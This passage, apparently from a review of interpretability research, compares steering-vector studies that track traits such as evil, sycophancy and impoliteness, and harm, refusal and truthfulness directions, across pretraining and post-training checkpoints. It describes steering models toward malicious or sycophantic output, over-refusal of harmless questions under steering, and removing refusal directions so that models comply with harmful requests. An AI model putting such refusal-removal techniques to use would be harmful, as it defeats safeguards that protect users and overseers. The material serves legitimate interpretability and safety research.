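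The base model's humour vector may have been a poor one. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares vectors extracted without training with a "shift adapter", a set of added vectors, one per layer, trained to produce a given behaviour. Across nine behaviours and 18 models, the adapter scored 0.68 and the best extracted vector 0.17. The two did equally well at making models write in bullet points, but only the adapter had any positive effect for a grumpy critic persona. A model can therefore respond to an added vector that extraction fails to find. But training an adapter could also produce a behaviour that the model did not previously have, so we could not tell from its success at a late checkpoint when humour became available.

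### Different prompts give different vectors for evil

Alex's character could also come across in other kinds of text, so the team wrote two more sets of prompts for the evil trait and gave them to the finished base model. The dialogue prompts contain sample conversations and stop just before Alex's next reply. The narration prompts contain sample stories, followed by a neutral situation for the model to continue. The team extracted a vector from each of the three formats and a fourth from all the continuations pooled, then tested every vector on every format.

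| Vector from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7* |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

(An asterisk again marks a result that was not significant, here after correction.)

Every vector worked best on dialogues, and the vector extracted from stories worked better on dialogues than the one extracted from dialogues. The format of the test affected the result more than the format used for extraction. Measuring a vector's effect on one kind of prompt does little to predict how strongly it would act on another.

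The vectors from the three formats were quite different, with pairwise cosines below 0.5. They may have had similar effects because each combines a shared direction for evil with a part specific to its format. If every pairwise cosine were 0.45, each vector would have a cosine of √0.45, or about 0.67, with the shared direction, which could produce most of the vector's effect.

If this is right, pooling the formats should give a better vector, because the parts specific to each format would partly cancel. The pooled vector averaged +12.4, no better than the +12.8 for descriptions alone. However, descriptions probably dominated the pool, since 72% of their generated pairs passed the filter, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. The experiment does not show whether there is one shared direction or several that each lead to malicious text.

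The team repeated the comparison with a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For each format, the vector selected using DeepSeek was nearly identical to the one selected using GPT-4.1-mini, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.93. All three vectors worked under both judges, but their ranking changed. The dialogue vector had the smallest average effect under GPT-4.1-mini but the highest average score under DeepSeek, 21.0 against 15.9 for descriptions.

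### How the vectors changed during pretraining

The earliest OLMo-3 vectors point in quite different directions from the final ones. Their cosine with the final vector for the same trait is about 0.3, an angle of over 70 degrees. This is far more overlap than chance would give, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. But adding the early vector at a strength of 0.5 moves the activations only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 along the final direction, and most of the movement is perpendicular to it.

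Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints are much more alike than those from distant ones, and the vectors change most early in training. On a map that places similar vectors close together, each trait follows its own path to a stable endpoint, with evil and impolite moving in parallel. Only the sycophantic vectors stay close to where they started.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then asked whether the content of the traits also changed. They had a language model sort the malicious continuations used for extraction into four categories, which the psychologist Roy Baumeister called the roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, revenge for wounded pride, harm in the service of an ideal, and sadism. Sadism became more common during pretraining in both OLMo-3 and Apertus. Among the sycophantic continuations, the share that avoided addressing a problem directly fell in OLMo-3 but not in Apertus.

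The rise in sadism may come from the prompts. At least one description says that Alex finds deep satisfaction in other people's pain, so sadistic continuations would become more common as the model got better at following the description. The labels were also checked against only 28 human labels, two of them for wounded pride.

### From pretraining to the post-trained models

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used vectors from the pretraining checkpoints to steer OLMo-3 after each stage of its post-training, up to the final chat model, OLMo-3 Instruct. They asked questions in the models' chat format, so they were now steering the assistant's answers instead of stories about Alex. The table compares the earliest vector for each trait, the one from the finished base model, and one extracted from the post-trained model.

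| Trait | Source of the vector | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 12.6 billion tokens | +1.1* | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Evil | finished base model | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 |
| Evil | the model itself | +32.3 | +17.2 | +19.4 |
| Sycophantic | 12.6 billion tokens | +3.2* | +4.3 | +4.7 |
| Sycophantic | finished base model | +9.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
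| Sycophantic | the model itself | +41.5 | +26.1 | +20.1 |
| Impolite | 12.6 billion tokens | +2.6* | +0.1* | +0.8* |
| Impolite | finished base model | +20.0 | +10.3 | +9.6 |
| Impolite | the model itself | +2.5* | +17.8 | +20.6 |
| Humorous | 21.0 billion tokens | +0.04* | +0.2* | +0.2* |
| Humorous | finished base model | +6.4 | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| Humorous | the model itself | +23.3 | +11.0 | +8.6 |

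The vectors from the finished base model raised every trait at every stage, although they came from text about a fictional man and the test used an assistant's answers. In the Instruct model, the base vector for evil had more than half the effect of the model's own vector, but the base vector for sycophancy had only about a third.

The abstract claims more broadly that vectors from within the first 0.22% of pretraining "remain effective" in the post-trained models. The table supports this only for sycophancy, where the effect was modest. The earliest evil vector raised the Instruct model's score by 0.09 points out of 100, a tiny change, though consistent across prompts (p < 0.001). For impoliteness, no vector from before 2.97 trillion tokens had a significant effect on the Instruct model. These results fit the map of the vectors, where only sycophancy stayed close to its starting point.

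The model could still be steered to be rude after supervised fine-tuning, so the paper's account of the individual post-training stages also needs some correction. The vector from the finished base model raised impoliteness by 20.0 points in the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's own vector raised it by just 2.5 points, which led the paper to conclude that supervised fine-tuning suppresses only impoliteness, and to attribute this to the polite demonstrations. Part of the gap may be due to the settings, because the team applied the base model's vector at layer 20 with a strength of 0.75, and the fine-tuned model's own vector at layer 16 with a strength of 0.5. The fine-tuned model's own vector may also have been poor if polite training left few clearly rude answers to extract it from.

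The base model's evil vector had a larger effect in the supervised fine-tuned model (+24.0) than in the base model (+16.5). The paper suggests that vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models. That could explain why the fine-tuned model's own vector was so strong, but not this increase, because both results use the vector extracted from the base model. The increase could come from the chat format, the slightly higher coefficient (0.55 instead of 0.5) or the fine-tuning itself.

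Preference tuning had a clearer effect. When the same base vectors were applied with the same coefficients before and after tuning, the effect of those for evil, impoliteness and humour roughly halved. The effect of the sycophancy vector fell less. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little except the effect of the humour vector, which was already weak. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that preference tuning causes most of the suppression, and the transfer results support this. They attribute the drops for evil and sycophancy to training against harmful content, but this explains the drop for humour less well.

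### The replication on Apertus

The team repeated the main experiments on 15 checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. Steering towards the evil and impolite traits already worked at the first public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens (1.4% of training), with effects of +10.9 and +22.9. The effect for sycophancy was similar to that for evil (+8.5), but it was not significant until 630 billion tokens. According to the paper, Apertus was easier than OLMo-3 to steer towards humour, but its Apertus results tables leave humour out.

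The steering strengths are a bigger problem. The main text states that each coefficient stayed the same across a model's checkpoints, but the appendix notes one exception. For evil in Apertus, a coefficient of 0.5 made the early checkpoints incoherent, so the team used 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 after that. The plot joins the results from both coefficients into one curve, under a heading that describes the traits as stable throughout pretraining.

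At a fixed coefficient, Apertus seems to have become harder to steer towards evil as training went on, though the change of coefficient from 0.2 to 0.5 obscures this. At 0.2, the effect was between +21.6 and +43.8 from 420 billion to 2.1 trillion tokens, then fell to +14.5 by 4.2 trillion. At the next checkpoint, with the coefficient at 0.5, it was +32.9. The last checkpoint's vector had an effect of only +14.0 when added to the finished base model at 0.2. Rescaling by activation length was supposed to make a given coefficient comparable across checkpoints, but the incoherence at 0.5 shows that a smaller push was enough to disrupt the early checkpoints, even relative to activation length.

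In the transfer tests on Apertus Instruct, the coefficient for evil also varied with the source of the vector. It was 0.6 for vectors from the first 1.26 trillion tokens, 0.4 for the next two checkpoints, and 0.3 for all later ones, though the paper's table of settings lists only 0.3. Even at the higher coefficients, the early vectors raised the evil score by no more than 9.2 points, and the last vector, at 0.3, raised it by 4.5. The paper describes vectors from before 13 trillion tokens as nearly ineffective, but the later ones did little better. Sycophancy and impoliteness transferred much better, with the last vectors raising their scores by almost 30 points, so the weak result seems specific to evil.

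### The persona selection model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues present their results as evidence for the persona selection model, an account of chat models that Marks and colleagues proposed three months earlier. In this account, a language model is something like an author who can write many characters, or personas. Pretraining teaches it to simulate these characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

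In its formal statement, *the persona selection model* treats post-training as updating a probability distribution over personas. Each training example, with input x and desired answer y, is evidence about what the Assistant is like:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) · P(y | x, persona)

Suppose the model starts with equal probabilities for a considerate Assistant persona and a hostile one. The considerate persona would give a certain polite answer with probability 0.8, and the hostile one with probability 0.2. Training on that answer raises the probability of the considerate persona from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second example of the same kind raises it to about 0.94. The hostile persona becomes unlikely, but its probability never reaches zero, and something in a later conversation could raise it again.

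The transfer results fit this picture. The base model's vectors still work after post-training, as expected if the old personas remain available, and preference tuning makes most of the traits harder to bring out but does not eliminate them. Marks and colleagues do not predict how early in pretraining the personas should form, so the onset at 12.6 billion tokens adds to their account but does not test it.

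Successful transfer shows that the later layers of the post-trained model still respond to a direction from pretraining in roughly the same way. Transfer is not guaranteed, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) found that a truthfulness direction carried over from base models but a refusal direction mostly did not. The results for evil and the other traits are therefore evidence that post-training largely preserved the model's response to those directions.

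These results are weaker evidence that post-training only "tunes its volume", in the paper's words. The post-trained models' own vectors were mostly much stronger than those from the base model, so post-training may have changed the directions or added to them. A transfer test also cannot detect a trait direction that exists only after post-training, because there is no base vector to transfer. Marks and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own evidence. If representations that persist from pretraining are easier to interpret than new ones, researchers will mostly find the older ones. They also cite studies that found a small share of features specific to post-trained models, often related to behaviours such as refusal.

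The four traits also do not show how the Assistant itself came about. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this more directly in *The Assistant Axis*, using three chat models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They extracted vectors for hundreds of characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and found that the characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the default Assistant. They repeated the analysis on the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, and found nearly the same main directions. However, they gave the base model text that the chat model had written, so the comparison shows that the base model could distinguish these characters when reading, but not that it would have produced them in its own writing.

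A closer test of the persona selection model would measure where the unsteered chat model lies along the base model's trait vectors after each stage of post-training. If preference tuning works by selecting a kinder character, it should move the Assistant's ordinary answers away from evil along a direction that already existed in the base model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how each model responds to steering along these vectors, but did not report whether post-training had moved the model along them.

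## Directions for harm, refusal and truthfulness across checkpoints

The trait vectors from OLMo-3's base model still worked after post-training, though mostly less well than vectors from the post-trained models themselves. Refusal is a harder test of the idea that post-training only adjusts directions already present, because developers deliberately train chat models to refuse harmful requests. To refuse such a request, a model has to distinguish it from a harmless one and then act on the difference, and it may learn one of these skills long before the other.

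In a 2026 report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tracked harm directions across 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3. Their report is the most detailed record of these directions through training, but they describe it as exploratory, and several of their results are more useful as warnings about method than as evidence of when the directions develop.

### Earlier work on Amber

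In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on all 360 checkpoints of Amber. They trained them to separate true from false answers, toxic from harmless statements, stereotyped from fair sentences, sentences with typos from clean ones, and examples that respected privacy from those that did not. The probes' accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers.

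Each probe's training and test sentences came from the same dataset, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting typical wording. For instance, the typos were letters switched at random between upper and lower case, which a probe could detect without any information about meaning.

The team also made steering vectors by difference of means. They took one for truthfulness from the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to AmberChat, a chat model built on Amber. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the share of answers a judge model rated true rose from 39% to 73%. A vector made from AmberChat itself raised it to 70%. The answers stayed informative, so the model wasn't simply avoiding the questions. Side effects included a drop in accuracy from 54% to 50% on a test about stereotypes.

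This is good evidence that a direction from the middle of pretraining can work in a chat model. It doesn't show when such directions start to work, because the main steering results use a single checkpoint. Qian and colleagues did sample other checkpoints, and found that those with more accurate probes tended to give better steering vectors. She and colleagues later reported a similar pattern for Crystal.

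### How the OLMo-3 study measured harmfulness

Maruyama and Pace used checkpoints ranging from the untrained network to the final Instruct model. Of the 28 from the main pretraining stage, ten are from the first 9,000 steps and the last is from step 900,000. By then, at about 4.2 million tokens per step, the model had trained on roughly 3.8 trillion of the stage's 5.9 trillion tokens. They skipped the rest of the stage and resumed with midtraining.

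The harmful requests came from the BeaverTails dataset and fell into seven categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. For each category and checkpoint, the researchers computed a direction pointing towards harm as the difference of means between 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. They used layer 15 throughout because it best separated the two kinds of request in the Instruct model. This choice may favour later checkpoints, and the best layer for classifying is not necessarily the best for steering.

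They then tested each direction as a classifier on about 150 new requests per category. They scored each one by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### High scores from surface wording

Even the untrained network, which had learned nothing about harm, scored about 0.9 or higher. A network with random weights still gives each token its own fixed vector. If the harmful requests share certain words, their average activation contains more of those words' vectors, and new requests with the same words will be classified as harmful.

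To remove this cue, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test requests in different vocabulary. In some categories the early scores dropped from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, the scores stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network, so the rewritten requests must still have contained some surface cue. The rewriting instructions may have introduced one. Maruyama and Pace told the model to match the length and punctuation of the original training requests, and suggested obscure slang, only when it was rewriting harmful requests.

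The researchers also used test sets from *False Sense of Security* (2025), which warns that probes for malicious requests often fail on unfamiliar data. In one version, the harmless requests are copies of the harmful ones with the harmful content replaced and the sentence structure kept. On this version, the untrained network scored close to chance, and scores rose more steadily during training. In another version, the harmless copies are also paraphrased, so their sentence structure differs too. Early scores were high again on this version, which suggests that the directions were also responding to sentence structure.

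When the labels were shuffled, the score averaged 0.51 over 20 runs, about what chance would give, but individual runs varied much more later in training. At late checkpoints the activations were so well organised that a slight imbalance in the random groups could produce a direction with a high score. One good result on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a model represents harm, and even weaker evidence of when it began to do so.

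### How the seven categories relate

The directions for drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence stayed close together throughout training, while the privacy direction remained the furthest from the others. Hate speech and discrimination were mostly in between. The categories did not merge into a single direction, and the researchers conclude that they share a structured region of activation space.

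How much the directions for different harm categories share is uncertain, because the harmful requests came from BeaverTails and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Suppose the harmless requests average (0, 0) and two harm categories average (4, 1) and (4, −1). The two categories' directions then have a cosine similarity of 15/17, or 0.88. But if the first number reflects only the difference in style between the datasets, harmless requests in the BeaverTails style would average (4, 0). Subtracting that instead would give (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposite directions. The differences between categories are harder to explain by dataset style, although part of that pattern was already visible in the untrained network and so must come from the wording.

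The categories' average activations also changed most at the same few points in training, and the average for harmless requests changed with them. This suggests that training was reorganising the activations as a whole, and that little of the change was specific to harm.

The lengths of the directions changed a lot at first and then settled, by about step 100,000 to 200,000 according to an earlier draft of the report. After that, the directions mainly rotated. The largest rotation came between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model, and it persisted through the rest of post-training.

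### Why a good classifier can steer badly

A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests without matching what the later layers use.

Suppose harmful requests have an average activation of (4, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0), and the later layers produce a refusal when the second number is high. The difference of means, (4, 1), separates the groups easily, mostly by the first number. But adding a vector of length 1 in that direction, (0.97, 0.24), raises the second number by only 0.24. Adding a vector of the same length along (0, 1) would raise it by 1.

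*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tests this idea by restricting probes to directions that strongly affect later layers. The restriction lowered median classification accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but made the probes much better at steering, especially in the early and middle layers. Much of what an ordinary probe uses to classify therefore has little influence on the output.

A probe that classifies perfectly can still steer a model much less effectively than a difference of means. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.1 70B separated two kinds of heading in the model's reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers steered with it to reduce tool calls, average tool use was 1.235, compared with 0.235 for a difference of means and 1.755 for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

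*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in models that had largely stopped refusing.

### Steering the Instruct model with older harm directions

Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the Instruct model, with coefficients from −2 to 2. A judge model classified each answer as a refusal, a compliant answer or incoherent text. Half of the test questions were harmful and half were harmless. The model refused about 31% of them without steering.

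Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made the text incoherent. They still did not control refusal reliably after being rescaled to the size of the model's activations, so their length was not the only problem. From about step 100,000, or 420 billion tokens, the directions began to change the refusal rate predictably, though modestly. Directions taken after post-training had much larger effects, even at small coefficients.

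Pushing towards harm increased refusals. In some cases the model refused nearly every question, so it must have been refusing harmless questions as if they were harmful. Pushing the other way reduced refusals only slightly. This is partly because a rate of 31% can rise by 69 points but fall by only 31. The researchers also point out that harm is only one influence on refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent the two separately, so the refusal rate is an indirect measure of whether a harm direction works.

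These tests show which checkpoints provide a useful direction for steering the finished model, not when the checkpoints themselves became steerable. With only six checkpoints, the timing is also approximate. The report doesn't describe a control test with random directions.

The same directions also worked as classifiers on other checkpoints from around step 80,000 onward. Directions from these checkpoints worked on both other pretraining checkpoints and post-trained models, and directions from post-trained models worked on pretraining checkpoints back to about that step. Maruyama and Pace take this as a sign that post-training did not create the final directions from scratch. However, this test used familiar data, where shared vocabulary could also explain the success.

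The large rotation during fine-tuning could partly explain the difference in steering, since a direction found during pretraining would no longer quite match the one in the fine-tuned model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson measured such a rotation in the same model for three related directions, which separate moral from neutral text. By the end of pretraining, these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with those in the final base model. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them unchanged.

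After a 40-degree rotation, about three quarters of a push along the old direction would still act along the new one. If harm directions rotated by a similar amount, the rotation alone would not explain why post-training directions have much larger effects. Another possible explanation is that new connections formed between harm and refusal.

His dates for moral concepts call for the same caution as those for harm. His probe was 100% accurate at every checkpoint, and the directions at step 1,000 already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with the final ones, even though Moskvoretskii and colleagues found OLMo-3's text at that step too incoherent to use. Both results could partly reflect vocabulary.

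### Refusal before and after post-training

Reblitz-Richardson found much less continuity for refusal itself. He computed a refusal direction in OLMo-3 Instruct and a precursor from the same contrast in the base model. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.155, about twice what he would expect from unrelated directions with similar statistics. Across 13 checkpoints from long-document training, the last stage before post-training, the precursor settled into its final form without moving closer to the Instruct direction. He concludes that post-training largely built the refusal direction. These checkpoints do not show how the precursor developed before long-document training.

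In 42 pairs of matched requests, he also replaced parts of one request's moral representation with those from the other. Replacing more of the representation had a larger effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal levelled off after he replaced a single harm direction. Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend on a narrow part of its moral representation. In the same kind of test on Llama-3.1, refusal depended on broader moral content.

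A low cosine alone does not show that a direction will fail to steer. The vectors for evil from different text formats also had low cosines, yet worked on one another's prompts. Du and colleagues tested refusal directions by steering models based on Llama-3.1-8B. They added a direction to the activations to make models refuse harmless requests, and removed it to stop them from refusing harmful ones. The table shows how often the models refused.

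| Model and requests | No intervention | Model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, harmless (direction added) | 1% | 59% | same as own |
| Fine-tuned, harmless (direction added) | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct, harmless (direction added) | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Base, harmful (direction removed) | 21% | 17% | same as own |
| Fine-tuned, harmful (direction removed) | 99% | 79% | 99% |
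| Instruct, harmful (direction removed) | 98% | 1% | 95% |

Post-training did not have to create refusal from scratch. The base model already refused about a fifth of the harmful requests, in line with a 2024 finding that base models sometimes refuse. Adding the base model's own direction to its activations made it refuse most harmless requests too. Du and colleagues also found that directions from post-trained models work in base models.

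However, the base direction had little effect in the Instruct model, whether the team added or removed it. The team added each direction at its original length, so a short base vector could partly explain the 8%, but length does not matter when removing a direction. The base direction's 85% success in the fine-tuned model complicates the paper's conclusion that base refusal directions generally transfer poorly. The fine-tuned model is a separate version trained on another dataset, not an intermediate stage of Instruct, so how much of the base model's refusal direction survives may depend on the post-training data and method.

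The team counted answers that began with phrases such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". This count could include answers in which a base model says it doesn't know how to help, rather than refusing because a request is harmful.

Some base models refuse less often. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared released OLMo checkpoints and found that the base model rarely refused and had no direction that controlled refusal. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests and had a direction that controlled refusal. That direction changed little in later training stages, but its effect on refusal grew stronger.

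The pretraining data may explain some of these differences, since many corpora now contain chatbot conversations. Developers can also add refusals on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 1.0% or 2.9% of the time against base models trained with regular reflections on safety, compared with 9.9% for the ordinary base model. A base model's refusals are therefore not evidence that refusal arises naturally from predicting web text.

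### Truthfulness directions

The results for truthfulness fit much better with the idea that post-training preserves existing directions. Du and colleagues used directions from the Llama-3.1-8B base model to change the post-trained models' answers about simple statements from "TRUE" to "FALSE" or the reverse. Across six datasets, the effects of the base model's direction and each post-trained model's own direction differed by at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 is a complete change.

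The prompts included examples ending in "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the team computed the direction at the last token before the answer. The direction may therefore partly represent which word comes next, and post-training would have little reason to change that. If so, the result is less relevant to whether a model writes truthfully in ordinary conversation.

Maruyama and Pace also tracked a truthfulness direction in OLMo-3, using statements about cities and their countries. Its score rose during pretraining, whereas the harm directions scored near the maximum from the start. The true and false statements have the same form ("The city of Paris is in France"), so their wording offers fewer cues. The researchers also suspect that the difference between the datasets explains the contrast, but they had no separate test set to check whether the truthfulness score depended on other surface cues.

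*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows how next-token prediction could produce a truthfulness direction. The researchers trained a one-layer model on sequences with two subjects, each followed by an attribute. In 80% of sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. If the first attribute is correct, the second will be too, so the model can predict it with more confidence. In phases, the model learned a direction that separated true from false first pairs, and it adjusted its confidence accordingly. A similar direction could form even when all the training sequences were true.

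Ordinary text could provide the same incentive if accurate statements tend to appear together, but it also contains many widely believed falsehoods. A large model may therefore learn a direction for what sounds true rather than what is true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that further pretraining does not steadily improve a model's ability to tell the two apart.

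## Why the studies give such different dates

When a direction seems to appear depends heavily on the test. For harm in OLMo-3, classification scores were already high before training began, but only directions taken from about 420 billion tokens onward steered the finished model predictably. The onset dates for anger in Crystal and character traits in OLMo-3 come from tests that differ in nearly every respect.

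| | Crystal | OLMo-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Study | She and colleagues | Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 7 billion |
| Tokens in the whole run | about 1.38 trillion | 6.08 trillion |
| First checkpoint tested | about 410 billion tokens | 4.2 billion tokens |
| Reported onset | about 68% | about 0.2% |
| Onset in tokens | about 975 billion | 12.6 billion |
| Concept | anger | evil, sycophancy, impoliteness |
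| Training before the test | brief dialogue fine-tuning | none |
| Text used to make the vector | pairs of scenarios written by ChatGPT | the checkpoint's own continuations, filtered |
| Vector | first principal component of the differences | difference of means |
| Layers steered | top 10 of 32 | layer 16 |
| Strength | fixed coefficient, 40 or about 10 | half the average activation length |
| Test | reply to an insult | continuation of a sentence about Alex |
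| Judge | ChatGPT, with a reference reply worth 10 | GPT-4.1-mini, from 0 to 100 |
| Sign of success | visible rise in the rating | statistically significant rise over the unsteered score |
| Random-direction control | none reported | yes |

### From percentages to tokens

As a percentage of training, the Crystal onset is more than 300 times later than the OLMo-3 onset. Part of this difference comes from the lengths of the runs, since 1% of OLMo-3's training is far more text than 1% of Crystal's. Measured in tokens, the Crystal onset is about 77 times later (975 / 12.6).

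The Crystal figure depends on reading the percentages as shares of phase 2 alone. If they are shares of the whole run, the onset is at 0.68 × 1.38 trillion, or about 940 billion tokens, and the ratio is 75. The ratio is nearly the same in weight updates, because both developers used batches of a little over 4 million tokens.

The gap also remains if we count only natural language. This check matters because Crystal's training data contained a lot of code, which might teach a model little about anger. By the 68% mark, Crystal had processed about 561 billion tokens of natural language, with 328 billion in phase 1 and 233 billion in phase 2. That is 45 times OLMo-3's 12.6 billion tokens, which include code.

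She and her colleagues could not have found an onset as early as OLMo-3's, because their first checkpoint had already been trained on about 410 billion tokens. The results do conflict between that checkpoint and the 68% mark. They saw no notable effect of steering towards anger in that period, whereas at 415 billion tokens, steering raised OLMo-3's scores by 15.6 points for evil, 27.1 for impoliteness and 42.5 for sycophancy.

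The choice of concept could matter a lot. Within OLMo-3, humour became reliably steerable only at 2.97 trillion tokens, about 236 times as many as the first three traits needed, although the team also steered it less strongly. Differences between concepts can therefore be larger than the gap between the studies. Still, anger seems much closer to impoliteness than to humour, and it is not rare in web text, so the choice of concept alone probably does not explain the later onset in Crystal.

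### A fixed push on changing activations

The relative strength of Crystal's fixed coefficient could have changed during training if the activations grew or shrank. For example, a vector of length 10 is half as long as an activation of length 20, but only one eighth as long as one of length 80. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling their vectors to the activations.

Their appendix plots the average activation lengths for OLMo-3 but does not list the values. She and colleagues published no activation lengths for Crystal, so it isn't clear whether its activations grew or shrank.

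Activation growth alone would make steering look weaker later in training, the opposite of what happened in Crystal. But it could still produce a late onset if the steering vector was too strong at first. If steering works only when the vector is between 0.1 and 0.6 times as long as the activations, a vector of length 10 would make the text incoherent at an activation length of 12, where the ratio is 0.83, and work well at 20, where it is 0.5. The apparent onset would then mark the point at which the activations had grown long enough for that vector to work.

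The evidence for this in Crystal is mixed. Steering lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice tests at early checkpoints, as an excessive push might. But Crystal also prints a reply that ChatGPT rated for anger, and it is a long, fluent apology. The paper does not identify the checkpoint that produced it. If it came from an early steered checkpoint, the push was probably too weak or in the wrong direction, since a push strong enough to break the model would have produced worse text.

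The team chose the coefficient by trial and error, and all the published examples comparing coefficients come from CrystalChat, which the developers built from the last phase 2 checkpoint. A coefficient that works at the end of training may not work in the middle. Scaling by activation length would reduce this problem but not remove it, because early Apertus checkpoints became incoherent at a relative strength at which later ones stayed coherent.

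The number of layers steered also affects the total strength of the steering. A principal component normally has length 1, so a coefficient of 40 adds a vector of length 40 at each of ten layers. If those vectors point in similar directions, their sum could approach 400 by the top of the network, or 100 with a coefficient of 10. In OLMo-3, the team added one vector at a middle layer, which left many later layers to turn the change into coherent text. A vector added near the top affects the choice of the next word more directly.

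### How a gradual change can give a sudden vector

She et al. attribute the failures at early checkpoints to noisy vectors. Their extraction method may have increased this noise, and may also have made the onset look more sudden.

Suppose every difference between paired activations contains the same small shift towards anger, plus independent noise of equal size in each of the 4,096 dimensions. Averaging over 256 pairs reduces the noise, so the difference of means points at least partly towards anger even when the shift is small. According to a standard result in statistics, the first principal component instead points in an essentially random direction until the shift is large enough compared with the noise, and then quickly lines up with the shift.

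Let r be the squared length of the shift divided by the noise variance in one dimension. With 256 pairs, the critical value of r is √(4,096/256) = 4. The table gives the expected cosine similarity between each kind of vector and the true direction, assuming the researcher does not centre the differences first.

| r | Difference of means | First principal component |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | about 0 |
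| 4 | 0.45 | about 0 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

A model whose representation of anger improved slightly at every checkpoint could therefore look unsteerable for a long time and then become steerable within a few checkpoints. Steering the same model with a difference of means would improve steadily. Real activations have more noise in some directions than in others, so the table illustrates the effect but does not estimate its size in Crystal.

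The early Crystal checkpoints fit this explanation, because their first principal component did not yet stand out from the next few. But if a mean difference had detected anger much earlier, the two methods should have produced different heatmaps of ID scores, and She and colleagues note that the heatmaps can be similar. Only comparing how well the two kinds of vector steer would settle this.

The texts used for extraction also differed. If an early checkpoint wrote a malicious continuation only one time in ten, averaging over all its continuations would shrink the shift towards malice to about a tenth of its size in the malicious ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided this by removing the failed continuations. They also averaged over all the generated tokens, which reduced the noise within each continuation.

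The Crystal paper used prewritten scenarios, so there were no failed continuations to remove. But its method records only the activation at the last token, and depends on how well the checkpoint represents a situation such as a stranger jumping a queue. A checkpoint might write angry text before it reliably connects such a situation with anger at that token.

### Dialogue training, code and the learning rate

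The brief dialogue training could explain the late onset only if it affected early checkpoints more strongly than late ones, because the late checkpoints received it too and still responded to steering.

After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-3's own vector for impoliteness, a closely related trait, lost most of its effect, although the base model's vector still worked. That fine-tuning was far more extensive than the training given to the Crystal checkpoints, but the result is a good reason to test each checkpoint with and without dialogue training.

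Crystal's developers also changed the data mix during training, but not near the 68% mark. Based on the stage lengths Liu and colleagues report, the mix changed at 25% and 92% of the whole run, while the onset for anger comes at about 71%, well inside the second stage. That stage included two passes through the code data, but if the developers mixed the data evenly, the second pass began halfway through the stage, well before the onset.

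The switch to mostly code could have had a slower effect, for example by disturbing the model's representation of emotions until the model had seen enough ordinary text to restore it. The model's general language ability did not collapse. Tao and colleagues report that accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible continuations, rose from 69.7% at the end of phase 1 to 72.9% at the end of phase 2, while accuracy on RACE stayed at about 38%. But neither test measures emotion, so checkpoints from phase 1 would be much better evidence.

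Liu and colleagues shuffled Amber's whole dataset before training and kept the same mix throughout. Amber's ID scores for the emotions still rose during training in much the same way as Crystal's, so the scores can rise without a change of data. There are no steering results for Amber, so it remains unclear whether the change of data affected when steering began to work.

The learning rate is a poor explanation for a sharp change at 68%. The values that Tao and colleagues report for the start and end of each phase fit a linear decline, which would put the rate at the 68% mark at about 0.0029, a third of its value at the start of phase 2, with no sudden drop nearby. Steering worked in OLMo-3 after only 3,000 steps, long before the end of the run, so it does not generally require the learning rate to decay first. A falling rate might still have made Crystal's vectors gradually less noisy.

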